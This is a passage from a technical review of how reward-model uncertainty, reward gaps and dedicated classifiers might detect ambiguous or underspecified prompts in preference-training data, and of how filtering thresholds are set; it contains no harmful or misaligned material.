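Gaps based on different numbers of samples aren't comparable, because a gap of 3 standard deviations would be ordinary with 8 samples but very small with 64. Yu and colleagues sampled 32 responses per prompt for a larger model, Llama 3.3-70B-Instruct, but reused the cut-off of 0.042 that they had chosen with 64. For normally distributed rewards, that cut-off corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.0090 with 64 samples and 0.0101 with 32, so it allowed about 13% more spread for the larger model. They also applied RIP to HelpSteer2, which has only two responses per prompt. A single gap between two responses has an error of 76%, so it is almost useless for estimating how widely responses to that prompt scatter.

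The standard deviation of all the rewards would be a better measure for comparing prompts, because its expected value barely depends on the number of samples and its error gets smaller with more samples.

It is also less sensitive to rare, very bad responses, whereas all three RIP measures depend on the worst response. If one response in a hundred breaks down, for instance by repeating a phrase until it reaches the length limit, a sample of 64 has a 47% chance of containing at least one, compared with 8% for a sample of 8. Yu and colleagues tried using the 25th-percentile response as the rejected one. Filtering by gap then worked slightly better and filtering by the rejected reward slightly worse, so neither choice of rejected response was clearly better for training.

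Large samples are still useful because they are more likely to include a rare reading. If a model takes the Giants to be the baseball team in 5% of its responses, the probability of seeing that reading at least once is 0.34 with 8 samples and 0.96 with 64. Yu and colleagues found that filtering helped with 8, 16, 32 and 64 samples, and that the benefit grew with the number of samples.

### Why both small and large gaps can be warning signs

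Lee and colleagues found that preferences are most uncertain when the reward gap between two responses is small, and gave such pairs less weight in training. RIP, by Yu and colleagues, removes prompts with large gaps. These approaches are compatible because they use the gap to measure different things. For Lee and colleagues, a small gap means it is hard to tell which of two given responses is better. Yu and colleagues measure how much the responses to a prompt vary, using the gap between the highest and lowest scores.

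Suppose a model gives four responses to each of three prompts:

| Prompt | Rewards | Gap, best to worst | Probability of preferring the best to the worst | Aleatoric uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Thank you." | 2.0, 2.0, 2.1, 2.1 | 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| The Giants and the playoffs | 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.1 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| Fix a function that is missing | −2.0, −0.5, 1.0, 3.0 | 5.0 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

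The first prompt, the thank-you message from Lee and colleagues, has high uncertainty. RIP's gap measure would not flag it, though RIP's length measure might. The last prompt has almost no uncertainty about the preference, because its best response is clearly better than its worst, but the gap measure would flag it because its responses scatter widely.

One prompt can produce both results, depending on which responses we compare. If 64 rewards have a standard deviation of 1.5, the highest and lowest will typically differ by about 7. But about one time in five, two responses picked at random will have rewards that differ by less than 0.5, so the preference between them will be close to even.

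Applying both measures to the same pair doesn't help, because aleatoric uncertainty falls as the gap grows. A developer who flagged pairs with either high uncertainty or a large gap would flag those with the smallest and largest gaps and keep only the ones in between.

The first two rows show a harder problem. "Thank you" is clear and the Giants question is ambiguous, but their rewards are almost the same. As with single pairs, average rewards can't distinguish a tie from an even split between readings, and sampling more responses doesn't help.

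### Comparing rewards across prompts

The reward of the rejected response also may not be comparable across prompts, because training on preference pairs leaves an arbitrary constant in each prompt's rewards. Suppose the responses to one prompt have rewards of 1, 2 and 3, and those to another have rewards of 11, 12 and 13. The gap between the highest and lowest reward is 2 for both prompts. A filter that removes prompts with a lowest reward below 5 would delete the first and keep the second, even though the 10-point difference between them may come entirely from the constants.

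This problem affects RIP's reward measure but not its gap or length measures. It may have been mild in the main experiments, because ArmoRM's training data included ratings of single responses, which tie scores to a fixed scale. It could be much worse with a reward model trained only on preference pairs.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, measured how this affects the selection of data. They first calculated what share of the variation in scores lies between prompts, as opposed to between responses to the same prompt:

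| Dataset | Share for reward models and automated judges | Share for human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.45 to 0.65 (18 scorers) | 0.26 |
| HelpSteer2 | 0.34 to 0.64 (6 reward models) | −0.01 |

The small negative value is an estimate of a share close to 0. Correcting for noise in the HelpSteer ratings raises the human share to between 0.32 and 0.42, still below every scorer's. Automated scores therefore depend on the prompt more than human ratings do.

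The human ratings are also relevant to RIP's first hypothesis, that bad prompts lead to bad responses. If it is true, ratings of responses to the same prompt should be similar. They are in HelpSteer, but not measurably in HelpSteer2. This may be because HelpSteer2 contains few bad prompts. But the two datasets also differ in their raters, rating procedures and sources of responses, and Modrzejewski and Radzikowski couldn't separate these explanations.

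An obvious remedy is to subtract each prompt's average reward. One test of this used 378 HelpSteer prompts, each with four responses that people had rated. It averaged the rewards of 12 newly generated responses to each prompt, subtracted that average from the rewards of the four rated responses, and kept the 30% of rated responses with the highest resulting scores. The subtraction didn't change the order of responses to the same prompt, so it could only change how responses to different prompts ranked against each other.

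Subtracting each prompt's average reward made the selection worse for all six main reward models, lowering the average helpfulness of the selected responses by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With raw scores, average helpfulness was 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. The constant is arbitrary in theory, but in practice the average reward had a correlation of 0.40 to 0.58 with the average human rating across HelpSteer prompts.

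Subtracting the average could be especially damaging when a developer is looking for unclear prompts. If every response to the bug-fix request is poor, the low average is the main evidence that something is wrong with the prompt. The subtraction removes that evidence, because the rewards then centre on 0 like those of any other prompt.

A better remedy may be to teach the reward model how prompts compare. When a model learns from several ratings per prompt, its squared error divides into two parts:

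error = error in the differences between responses + (average reward − average rating)².

The second part fixes the constant for each prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained models on 5,239 HelpSteer prompts with the correct average ratings, with averages shuffled between prompts, or without the second part, then tested them on 1,123 new prompts. For the larger of two model sizes (1.7 billion parameters), correct averages improved the helpfulness of the selected responses by 0.11 points over shuffled averages and by 0.12 points over training without the second part.

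The model trained without averages was nevertheless the best at ranking responses to the same prompt, with an accuracy of 0.761 against 0.753. Standard benchmarks such as RewardBench measure only that ability, so a developer who used such a benchmark to choose a reward model for filtering prompts could pick the wrong model.

Cut-offs on raw rewards also don't transfer reliably between datasets. A cut-off that kept 30% of responses in one half of HelpSteer kept 26% to 35% in the other half. On HelpSteer2, the same cut-off kept 46% to 60% for five of the six models.

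These experiments selected responses, and nobody labelled the prompts as clear or unclear. The results support using raw rewards within one dataset to find prompts whose responses people would rate poorly. Such prompts may be unclear, but they may equally be too hard for the models that answered them.

### Letting annotators reject every response

Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, propose fixing the constant when annotators label the data. Annotators see the responses and can choose one or reject them all. Rejection is the "outside option", and its reward is 0 for every prompt. With two responses that have rewards R₁ and R₂, the probability of choosing the first is

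exp(R₁) / [1 + exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)],

and the 1 in the denominator stands for rejection. A positive reward then means that an annotator is more likely to choose the response than to reject everything.

| Rewards | First response | Second response | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.06 |
| −2 and −2 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.79 |

An ordinary reward model would learn a gap of 0 in both rows, so it couldn't distinguish two good responses from two bad ones. The zero point can be stricter for some prompts than for others. Rho and Lee expect annotators to demand more from an answer to a factual question than from a piece of creative writing.

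They also test whole prompts. They sample 150 responses, count those with a positive reward as acceptable, and test whether the true share of acceptable responses could be above 5%. At their significance level of 0.01, a prompt fails if at most one of the 150 responses is acceptable. They call such prompts "hard", but the test doesn't separate difficult prompts from unclear ones.

Counting acceptable responses is safer than checking only the best one. In a test of 1,000 prompts, the top-scoring response wrongly appeared acceptable for 104 prompts with one sampled response and 210 with 32, because each additional response is another chance for a bad one to score highly by mistake.

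This method should work better for incomplete prompts than for ambiguous ones. If half the annotators would choose the football answer and the other half would reject it, its average reward is near 0, as it would be for a mediocre answer to a clear question. Averaging hides the disagreement, as it does with ordinary preference labels.

So far the evidence is thin. Rho and Lee used a language model with 270 million parameters to continue film reviews, and a sentiment classifier in place of human annotators. They counted a response as acceptable if it was positive, so their experiment can't show how people treat unclear prompts. Some suitable human data may already exist. Rho and Lee point out that annotators for the related HelpSteer2-Preference dataset could mark both responses as invalid, but its developers discarded those examples. The discarded examples would be worth checking to see how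 many had unclear prompts.

### When varied responses are legitimate

A general objection to measuring scatter is that good responses may differ. *Variability Need Not Imply Error* (Ilia and Aziz, 2024) discusses the question "What is a date?", which could refer to a fruit, a day or a romantic meeting. A model that gives all three answers is handling the question well. Semantic entropy, a popular uncertainty measure that groups sampled responses by meaning and calculates the entropy of the groups, would be high for this model. It would be just as high for a model with equally varied but nonsensical answers, and lower for a model that repeats one nonsensical answer.

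They propose measuring the share of sampled responses that are adequate, meaning they suit at least one plausible reading of the prompt. They call this share ProbAR, and a classifier or a language model judges each response. With 10 samples per question from OPT, an older family of language models, ProbAR was generally better than semantic entropy at predicting whether a model's main answer was correct. This held for both ambiguous and unambiguous questions about a passage of text. On 1,070 ambiguous general-knowledge questions, ProbAR also did better for three of the four model sizes. All the answers were short, so the results may not extend to long ones.

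The objection applies only partly to RIP's gap measure, which compares the rewards of responses rather than their meanings. 64 good poems about autumn can differ in every line and still get similar rewards. But legitimate variety can produce a large gap if the reward model is biased towards some kinds of response. If it scores long poems higher, responses to a prompt that doesn't specify a length will get both high and low rewards. RIP removes a prompt with a large gap even if its worst response is good. Yu and colleagues describe a group of removed technical prompts for which both the chosen and the rejected responses had high rewards.

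Checking whether responses are adequate, as well as how much they vary, would help with such cases. Ilia and Aziz suggest that when semantic entropy is high, a high share of adequate responses means that the model is reproducing legitimate variety, while a low share points to a lack of knowledge. An incomplete prompt that leads a model to invent the missing part should fall into the second group, along with questions that are too hard.

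The first of two remaining problems with ambiguous prompts is that a model may never produce responses that reflect different readings. On the ambiguous general-knowledge questions, Ilia and Aziz found that the sampled answers differed mostly in wording, so sampling more from the same model might not have revealed a second reading. Newer models may behave differently, but Llama's tendency to assume the United States in the earlier example suggests that the problem remains.

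The other problem is that an ambiguous prompt and an open-ended one can look the same. Both can produce varied responses that are nearly all adequate, since ProbAR accepts an answer to any plausible reading. They differ in how many of those responses a single user would accept. Someone who asked for a poem would be happy with most of the 64, but a baseball fan who asked about the Giants would have no use for the football answers. Of the measures described here, only predicted disagreement about single responses, as in the method of Zhang and colleagues, could detect that difference.

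## Testing whether the signal finds unclear prompts

Studies of uncertainty in reward models support three different claims:

- Scores with low uncertainty are more accurate.
- Uncertainty is higher where annotators disagree.
- Uncertainty is higher for unclear prompts than for clear ones.

Developers can search for unclear prompts this way only if the last claim is true, and it doesn't follow from the other two. Suppose that out of 1,000 prompts, 200 are unclear, 200 are clear but hard, and 600 are clear and easy. A reward model picks the better response 60% of the time on the hard prompts and 80% on the rest. If its uncertainty is high on exactly the 200 hard prompts, low uncertainty does indicate accurate scores, but every prompt with high uncertainty is clear.

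Annotator disagreement is closer to the target, but even a perfect detector of it would be poor at finding unclear prompts. In MultiPref, it would flag the 39% of pairs with diverging preferences, and underspecification would be a cause in only about a fifth of them. If a fifth of all prompts are unclear, it would also miss about 60% of the unclear ones, because annotators did not disagree significantly on those pairs. By the same calculation, it would miss about 75% in HelpSteer2.

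Most of the evidence so far concerns the first two claims. The rating classifier's AUROC of up to 0.65 measures how well it predicts disagreement, and the arithmetic and reversed-label tests used unfamiliar inputs and artificial noise. To test the last claim, people would have to label both high-uncertainty and low-uncertainty prompts as clear or unclear, without knowing the uncertainty. The 500 high-uncertainty and 500 low-uncertainty responses in the dropout study would have been suitable, but nobody reported how many of their prompts were unclear. Two other studies come closer to such a test.

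### The most divisive prompts in WildBench

Zhang and colleagues ranked the WildBench prompts by average predicted divisiveness and labelled the top 5% by hand. Of these 50 prompts, 21 (42%) involved disagreement about whether to comply or refuse, and 8 (16%) involved disagreement caused by underspecification. At least 21 fell into neither category.

The paper gives no rates for the other 95% of prompts, so we can't tell whether the ranking helped. If 5% of the rest were underspecified, the problem was about three times as common among the flagged prompts. If 16% were, the same share as in the flagged sample (8 out of 50), the ranking did no better than chance. That sample is also small, so the true rate among flagged prompts could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 29%.

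In HelpSteer2, the dataset used to train the classifier, underspecification was a cause of 22% of the diverging pairs examined. By this rough comparison, it was no more common among the flagged WildBench prompts than among disagreements in general. Disputes between complying and refusing were far more common among the flagged prompts, at 42% compared with 4% in HelpSteer2. WildBench may contain more requests that some models refuse. These disputes may also score higher on the measure of divisiveness, which is highest when a response is likely to get both 1s and 5s. A refusal could easily get a 1 from someone who considers the request harmless and a 5 from someone who considers it dangerous.

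Most of the refusal disputes would be false alarms for a developer looking for unclear prompts. In one example from MultiPref, the user asks what concepts would suit a video game about overthrowing the US government, which is controversial but clear. The refusal disputes were still relevant to Zhang and colleagues, who wanted to make automated judging fairer. WildBench's automated judge preferred the complying response in every one of these disputes. In six of the eight underspecified cases, one model had asked the user for clarification, and its response lost in five of those six.

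A small labelling study could test whether the ranking favours underspecified prompts. Annotators could label flagged prompts mixed with randomly chosen unflagged ones, without knowing which were which. If 16% of flagged prompts and 5% of unflagged ones were underspecified, a study with about 120 prompts in each group would find a statistically significant difference about four times out of five.

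### How many low-quality prompts RIP removed

Yu and colleagues compared the rates of low-quality prompts before and after filtering with RIP. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1-405B-Instruct rated WildChat prompts from 1 (most helpful) to 5 (lowest quality) without seeing any responses. A prompt counted as low-quality if both models gave it a 4 or 5. By this measure, 22.9% of the unfiltered prompts were low-quality, compared with 8.9% of those that RIP kept.

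RIP kept 4,538 of the 20,000 prompts in the main experiment. If the two rates apply to these sets, the counts are as follows:

| | Low-quality | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 4,580 | 15,420 | 20,000 |
| Kept | 404 | 4,134 | 4,538 |
| Removed | 4,176 | 11,286 | 15,462 |

RIP therefore removed about 91% of the low-quality prompts (its recall), but only about 27% of the prompts it removed were low-quality (its precision). The recall is high partly because RIP removed 77% of all the prompts. Removing the same number at random would have given a recall of 77% and a precision of 23%.

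The paper is inconsistent about which prompts the models rated. The text refers to the first 10,000 prompts in WildChat, while the caption of the results table refers to 20,000 and names only GPT-4 as the judge. This matters little if RIP kept a similar share of the rated prompts, because recall depends only on that share and the two rates:

recall = 1 − 0.227 × 0.089 / 0.229 = 0.91.

If RIP instead kept half of the rated prompts, recall would be 81% and precision 37%.

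Yu and colleagues also report results for each of RIP's three measures alone. They don't list the cut-offs for this comparison, but in the main experiment each measure had its cut-off at the median. If the same was true here, each filter kept half the prompts:

| Filter | Low-quality share of kept prompts | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of the rejected response | 10.4% | 77% | 35% |
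| Length of the rejected response | 13.9% | 70% | 32% |
| Reward gap | 17.7% | 61% | 28% |
| Random deletion of half | 22.9% | 50% | 23% |

The reward gap is the only one of the three measures that compares responses with each other, and it did worst. The length of the rejected response did better, though it uses the reward model only to choose that response. So most of RIP's success at removing low-quality prompts seems to come from finding prompts that lead to short or poor responses. None of the three measures estimates the reward model's uncertainty, so even a perfect result would have been only indirect evidence for using that uncertainty.

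"Low-quality" also doesn't mean the same as "unclear". Many of the removed prompts were fragments of film scripts, stories or code. Some of these would qualify as incomplete, but Yu and colleagues don't count ambiguous, underspecified or incomplete prompts separately. They noticed that the two judges sometimes gave low-quality prompts a 2 or 3, so the true recall could be lower.

RIP removed unsafe prompts more thoroughly, reducing their share from 12.27% to 0.00%. Yu and colleagues had the same two models answer each prompt three times, and counted the prompt as unsafe if any answer was a refusal on safety grounds. Refusals tend to be short and get low rewards, so two of RIP's measures detect them easily. Both RIP and the WildBench ranking, which might have found unclear prompts, were especially sensitive to refusals. A developer looking for unclear prompts should probably remove prompts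 that lead to refusals before ranking the rest.

### Disagreement between reward models on ordinary responses

The near-zero correlation in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* is evidence against relying on disagreement within an ensemble. The researchers simulated human preferences with a large "gold" reward model so that they would know the true quality of every response. They trained the two smaller models they compared on the gold model's labels.

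The correlation of −0.05 on ordinary responses means disagreement explained only about 0.25% of the variation in quality. The correlation of −0.70 on responses generated to provoke disagreement means it explained about half, but this partly reflects how the researchers generated them. They trained a language model to write text that one reward model would score high and the other low, so strong disagreement usually meant that one reward model had already rated the response as bad.

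These figures concern response quality, but they also provide indirect evidence about prompts. If unclear prompts led to both worse responses and more disagreement between reward models, disagreement should be higher where quality is lower. A correlation of −0.05 suggests that any such effect is small, unless the data contained few unclear prompts or the responses to them were as good as the others. Ensemble disagreement therefore probably can't be used to rank ordinary prompts by clarity.

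This result says less about estimates of aleatoric uncertainty, which can be high even when the reward models agree.

### Detectors that use no reward model

Researchers have tested other detectors directly on questions that people labelled as ambiguous or unambiguous. AmbigQA, the most common test set, consists of real search questions. One asks for the most common type of rock in the Earth's crust, but the answer depends on the part of the crust: it is granite under the continents and mafic rock under the oceans.

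The uncertainty of a language model's own answers is a weak signal of ambiguity on this dataset. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, sampled ten answers to each question and calculated six measures of uncertainty. With Llama-3.1-8B, each measure had an AUROC of 0.54 or 0.55. A simple classifier that used the model's internal representation had an AUROC of 0.71 for the last layer and 0.73 for a middle layer.

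They also trained ambiguity detectors for five language models, which reached AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.73 on AmbigQA. The detectors reached only about 0.62 on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions that another language model had labelled for underspecification. Even correct predictions could be close to 0.5. One detector gave a probability of 0.53 that "How many levels are there in Pac-Man?" was ambiguous, and 0.44 for a question about the number of lines in a sonnet.

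The gap between 0.54 and 0.73 suggests that a model can represent ambiguity internally without its answers becoming more uncertain. The same could be true of a reward model, since it also reads the prompt. If so, a classifier trained on the reward model's internal states might detect unclear prompts better than the reward model's uncertainty does, although the classifier would need labelled examples.

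Lee, Yoon and Lee (2026), in *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values*, try to separate ambiguity from lack of knowledge by clarifying the question and measuring how much the answers change. Their method, ShaQ, has a language model find the ambiguous phrases in a question and write possible clarifications of each. The model then answers the question under every combination of clarifications. If Y is the answer, x the question and C the clarification, the total uncertainty divides into

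H(Y | x) = I(Y; C | x) + E[H(Y | x, C)],

where H is entropy, E is the average over clarifications, and I is the reduction in entropy that clarification brings. Suppose a model names one year in half its answers to the Giants question and another year in the other half. The entropy is 0.69. If specifying the team makes the answers consistent, the entropy falls to 0 and ShaQ attributes all 0.69 to the question. If the model keeps guessing between the two years, clarification has removed nothing, and the problem is a lack of knowledge.

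ShaQ then divides the reduction among the ambiguous phrases. Each phrase gets its Shapley value, the average reduction from clarifying it over all the orders in which the phrases could be clarified. The averaging matters when phrases depend on each other. For example, in a sentence about a man in a suit who walks into a bank, learning that the man is a robber also rules out "riverbank" as the meaning of "bank".

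ShaQ's AUROC was 0.66 on AmbigQA with GPT-4, and 0.78 with GPT-5.4 mini on AmbiEnt, a dataset of ambiguous sentences. An earlier method that clarifies the whole question at once scored 0.61 and 0.55, and semantic entropy scored 0.57 and 0.58.

Shi, Castellucci and colleagues (2025), in *Ambiguity Detection and Uncertainty Calibration for Question Answering with Large Language Models*, worked with questions that come with a supporting text or table. They repeatedly asked a language model to list every plausible answer, counted how often each one appeared, and trained a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, on patterns in the counts. It needed only six labelled examples, which they recombined into a larger training set. They compared its accuracy with that of two other approaches:

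| Detector | ASQA (search questions) | PACIFIC (finance) | ABG-COQA (stories) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking Llama 2 70B whether the question is ambiguous | 50.8% | 53.6% | 47.0% |
| Random forest on answers from Llama 2 70B | 64.6% | 61.6% | 70.8% |
| RoBERTa classifier trained on all the labelled data | 73.1% | 73.3% | 75.1% |

Asking Llama 2 directly did no better than guessing, but that model dates from 2023, and the newer models tested by Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle did better on a similar task. RoBERTa is even older and much smaller, but it was the most accurate because it was trained on the full set of labels. For a developer who can label a few thousand prompts, a classifier that takes the prompt as input is a strong alternative to any indirect signal.

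All these test sets contain only short questions or sentences, so the results may not carry over to the long and varied requests in chat logs. Nobody has tested a reward model's uncertainty on the same labels, so the two approaches can't yet be compared fairly. To be useful, a reward-based detector would have to beat an AUROC of about 0.73 on AmbigQA, or do nearly as well with less computation.

### Matched clear and unclear prompts

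In a large collection of prompts, uncertainty might be higher for the unclear ones because they are shorter, harder or about unusual subjects. The best way to rule this out is to compare two versions of the same prompt that differ only in clarity.

Richter and Papadakis (2026) have already run such an experiment on variation between responses in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*. They used 378 programming tasks from the MBPP+ benchmark, each with an ambiguous, an incomplete and a contradictory rewrite. They sampled ten programs per task from each of three language models and ran the programs on test inputs. Across MBPP+ and two other benchmarks, the programs disagreed 2.79 times as much on average when the task was underspecified. But for 50% to 73% of the rewritten MBPP+ tasks, depending on the model and the type of rewrite, all ten programs behaved identically.

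The programs often agreed with each other but failed the benchmark's tests. This happened for 23% to 55% of the rewritten MBPP+ tasks, compared with 10% to 11% of the originals. In one task, unclear even in its original form, the user asks for the maximum value in a list that mixes integers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 always wrote programs that returned the largest number, but the tests required the largest integer.

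A detector that relies on responses reflecting different readings will miss an ambiguous prompt if all the responses follow the same reading. RIP's reward gap will miss it too, unless the rewards vary for some other reason, such as style. The same problem limits uncertainty estimates for pairs of responses, because both responses will often follow the same reading.

A similar experiment on reward uncertainty could work as follows:

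1. Start with clear prompts from several subjects and levels of difficulty.
2. Write an unclear version of each prompt with about the same length.
3. Write a control version that changes the wording but removes nothing important.
4. Score the same set of responses under all three versions.
5. Sample new responses to each version and score those too.
6. Count how often the unclear version has the highest uncertainty.

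Scoring the same responses under each version of the prompt tests only the reward model. For the Giants question, the football and baseball answers should have a large reward gap when the prompt names the sport and a small one when it doesn't. Generating new responses for each version tests the whole procedure, including whether the language model always assumes the same reading. The control version shows how much uncertainty changes when clarity stays the same.

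The test should also include clear prompts with several good answers, because these can produce small reward gaps too. *RewardBench 2* (2025) uses such questions to check that a reward model has no strong preference among equally correct answers but still prefers any correct answer to a wrong one. If a detector flags these questions as often as unclear ones, it is responding to ties between answers.

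About 200 pairs would be enough to distinguish a detector that ranks the unclear version above the clear one 60% of the time from one that guesses. Success on matched pairs wouldn't guarantee a useful filter, though. Suppose removing a detail raises uncertainty by half the standard deviation among ordinary prompts. The increase could be visible in almost every pair, but among unrelated prompts, differences in subject and difficulty would hide much of it, and the AUROC would be about 0.64 if the scores are normally distributed. The matched test would show whether clarity affects uncertainty at all, but a test on unselected, labelled prompts would be needed to show whether the effect is large enough to use.

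### Building the unclear versions

Deleting words from a prompt doesn't necessarily make it unclear. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) at Scale AI developed a procedure that checks the effect of each deletion. They applied it to long tasks for AI agents, such as repairing software or moving information between workplace tools.

A language model first divides the task description into removable pieces of information. It labels each piece as a goal, a constraint, an input or context, and gives it two scores of 0, 0.5 or 1. Criticality is the estimated risk that the task will fail without the piece. Guessability is how easily an agent could infer it. Their product determines which pieces to remove:

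priority = criticality × (1 − guessability).

A file name that is essential and impossible to guess has a priority of 1, while an essential date that the agent could partly infer has a priority of 0.5.

The procedure can then change the chosen piece in three ways. In "Summarise sales_2025.csv as a one-page PDF", it could delete the file name, replace it with a vague reference like "the file", or replace "one-page PDF" with a generic phrase like "an appropriate format". The published benchmark uses only deletion, but replacement would be better for testing reward uncertainty because it keeps the prompt's length similar. Pu and colleagues found that vague references can be particularly difficult, since agents often make a confident wrong assumption, whereas a deletion may be easier to notice.

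Finally, agents attempt each altered task several times, and the outcomes determine its class:

| Class | Outcome of the attempts |
|---|---|
| Outcome-critical | All fail |
| Divergent | At least one succeeds, but the results differ |
| Benign | All succeed in the same way |
| New task | All fail the original checks in the same way, but complete the task as now written |

The last class covers changes such as dropping the age range from a request to find every user aged 18 to 34. The shorter request is clear but has a different meaning. A language model checks for such cases.

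For one of the three source benchmarks, the procedure produced 233 altered tasks, of which 146 were outcome-critical, 54 divergent, 15 benign and 18 new tasks. About one in seven was either still solvable every time or a different task, even though the procedure had selected pieces that seemed important. Without the trials, a researcher would have wrongly labelled these 33 tasks as underspecified. The final benchmark has 285 variants from the three sources.

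The benign variants would make good controls for testing a reward model's uncertainty because they have also lost text. If uncertainty rises as much for them as for the outcome-critical variants, the cause is the editing rather than the missing information.

LHAW covers underspecified and incomplete tasks but not ambiguous ones, which would need a separate set of prompts with two readings each. Its agent tasks would also be unfamiliar to a reward model trained on chat, so both versions of a task could have high epistemic uncertainty. Chat prompts usually have no automatic check for success, so the trials would need a substitute. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) provides one for research questions. It removes limits on scope, or obscures technical terms or the user's preferences, then scores the answers to both versions against the complete question. If the scores barely differ, the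 missing detail wasn't important.

### Reward models without the question

No published study appears to have measured a reward model's uncertainty on matched clear and unclear prompts. The closest experiment, in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025), measured scores instead. It gave reward models solutions to maths problems with and without the problem itself. Leaving out the problem is the most extreme form of an incomplete prompt.

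Removing the problem changed the scores less than removing parts of the solution did, and the ranking of solutions stayed fairly stable. In one test, a reward model picked the best of 16 solutions to each problem in four maths datasets. Average accuracy was 66.5% with the problem included, 66.1% with it removed, and 64.4% without any selection. Pairing a solution with the wrong problem, or changing the numbers in the problem, affected the scores more than removing the problem did. These reward models apparently respond much less to a missing problem than to one that contradicts the solution.

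If reward models for chat behave similarly, they could give a confident high score to well-written code that repairs an invented function. But the maths experiment may exaggerate the effect, because a worked solution usually repeats the important parts of the problem and these reward models learned to judge correctness rather than human preferences. Xu, Dong and colleagues also didn't measure uncertainty, which can rise even when scores stay the same.

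*Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* found that preference models generally predict preferences better when the prompt includes additional context, but sometimes ignore it. Training on examples in which the context strongly determines the preferred response greatly improved their use of context. Before testing uncertainty, researchers should therefore check whether a reward model's scores change when a prompt becomes clearer. If a reward model ignores the word "baseball", its uncertainty can't distinguish the two versions of the Giants question.

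## Setting the threshold for filtering training data

An uncertainty score ranks prompts or pairs, but a developer who filters a dataset also has to choose a cut-off. A loose cut-off leaves faulty prompts in the training data, while a strict one also deletes good prompts. Most studies evaluate a cut-off by training a model on the remaining data and measuring the model's performance, which doesn't show whether the deleted prompts were unclear.

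### Four ways to choose a cut-off

| Method | Assumption | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed value, such as a reward gap of 0.042 | Scores stay on the same scale | The reward model, the number of samples or the model writing the responses changes |
| Percentile, such as the most uncertain 20% | The developer knows roughly how much of the data is faulty | The new source of prompts is cleaner or dirtier |
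| Search over training runs | The validation score measures what the developer wants | The validation score has the same biases as the filter |
| Target error rate on labelled prompts | The labelled sample resembles the rest of the data | The source of prompts changes, or the sample is too small |

Fixed thresholds are the least reliable because reward gaps vary between datasets. *ξ-DPO* (2026) describes a variant of DPO that takes its main setting from a high percentile of the reward gaps in the training data. Across four datasets built from similar prompts, this setting ranged from 0.28 to 0.90. The gaps were smaller where ArmoRM, a stronger reward model, had ranked the responses.

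The scale can also change within one project. In *Stockmark-Nemotron-3-Nano-Omni-JapanDocReader*, Chen, Aida and colleagues (2026) train a model to turn images of Japanese documents into structured data, and keep only prompts whose responses vary enough in reward. The standard deviation of the rewards fell once the reward stopped penalising harmless differences in the order of extracted elements, so they advise setting the minimum standard deviation by percentile rather than reusing an old value.

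A percentile threshold doesn't depend on the scale of the uncertainty scores, but it fixes the share of the data that a developer deletes, whatever the data's quality. Suppose a detector scores every unclear prompt as more uncertain than every clear one, and a developer deletes the most uncertain 20% of 10,000 prompts. If 5% of the prompts are unclear, the developer deletes all 500 of them and 1,500 clear ones. If half are unclear, the developer deletes 2,000 of them and leaves 3,000 in the training data.

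Developers often choose what percentage of the data to remove by judgement. *P²-DPO* (2026) reports keeping about 95% of 5,733 preference pairs, removing extreme values at both ends, as a compromise between quality and quantity. In *ROPO*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) remove the pairs with the largest training losses. They found that removing 20% or 30% worked better than removing 10%, and recommend 20% because noise in preference data is usually between 20% and 30%. They acknowledge that a fixed percentage can delete too much or too little when the true noise rate is unknown. *Not All Rollouts Are Worth Learning* (2026) tests filters that remove 5% or 10% of pairs from data in which 20% or 40% of pairs are mismatched. Even with a perfect ranking, a 10% filter would leave half of the mismatched pairs in the 20% dataset and three quarters in the 40% dataset.

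A search over training runs avoids guessing the noise rate, but each candidate cut-off requires training a model. The result also depends on how informative the score is. *Users as Annotators* (2025) describes a filter that removes preference labels from users who seem inattentive. The experiments compared it with an ideal filter that knew how attentive each user was:

| Models that wrote the two responses | Win rate, no filter | Win rate, estimated attentiveness | Win rate, true attentiveness |
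|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B and Qwen 0.5B | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B and Llama 8B | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B and Qwen 7B | 59% | 59% | 67% |

When both responses came from the same model, the choices of attentive users were hard to distinguish from those of careless ones, and filtering didn't help. The ideal filter shows that improvement was still possible, but a better cut-off can't make up for a score that carries little information.

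A target error rate is the only one of the four methods that refers directly to unclear prompts. The developer labels a random sample as clear or unclear, decides how many clear prompts they can afford to lose, and sets the cut-off accordingly. With 100 unclear and 400 clear prompts in the sample, and a limit of 5% of the clear ones, the outcome depends on the detector's AUROC. If scores follow bell curves of equal width, it would be about this:

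| AUROC | Unclear prompts deleted, of 100 | Clear prompts deleted, of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 14 | 20 |
| 0.73 | 22 | 20 |
| 0.90 | 57 | 20 |

The rating classifier detected annotator disagreement with an AUROC of 0.65, and the best detector in the previous section reached 0.73 on ambiguous search questions. With either detector, a developer who wants to discard few clear prompts will miss most of the unclear ones.

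The limit on deleting clear prompts may still hold for a new source if its clear prompts get similar scores. The share of deleted prompts that are unclear varies much more between sources. In the first row it is about 40%, but it would drop to about 13% if only one prompt in twenty were unclear.

### Thresholds on the uncertainty of a score

Lou and colleagues come closest to using a target error rate to set the threshold, but they measured errors in the rewards rather than in the prompts. They tested a series of uncertainty thresholds on 2,000 held-out prompts, dropping a comparison if the uncertainty of either the chosen or the rejected response exceeded the threshold. They measured accuracy as how often the reward model preferred the chosen response in the remaining comparisons. Accuracy was higher at low uncertainty for both URM and URME. A developer could plot accuracy against the threshold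 and choose the threshold that gives, say, 90% accuracy.

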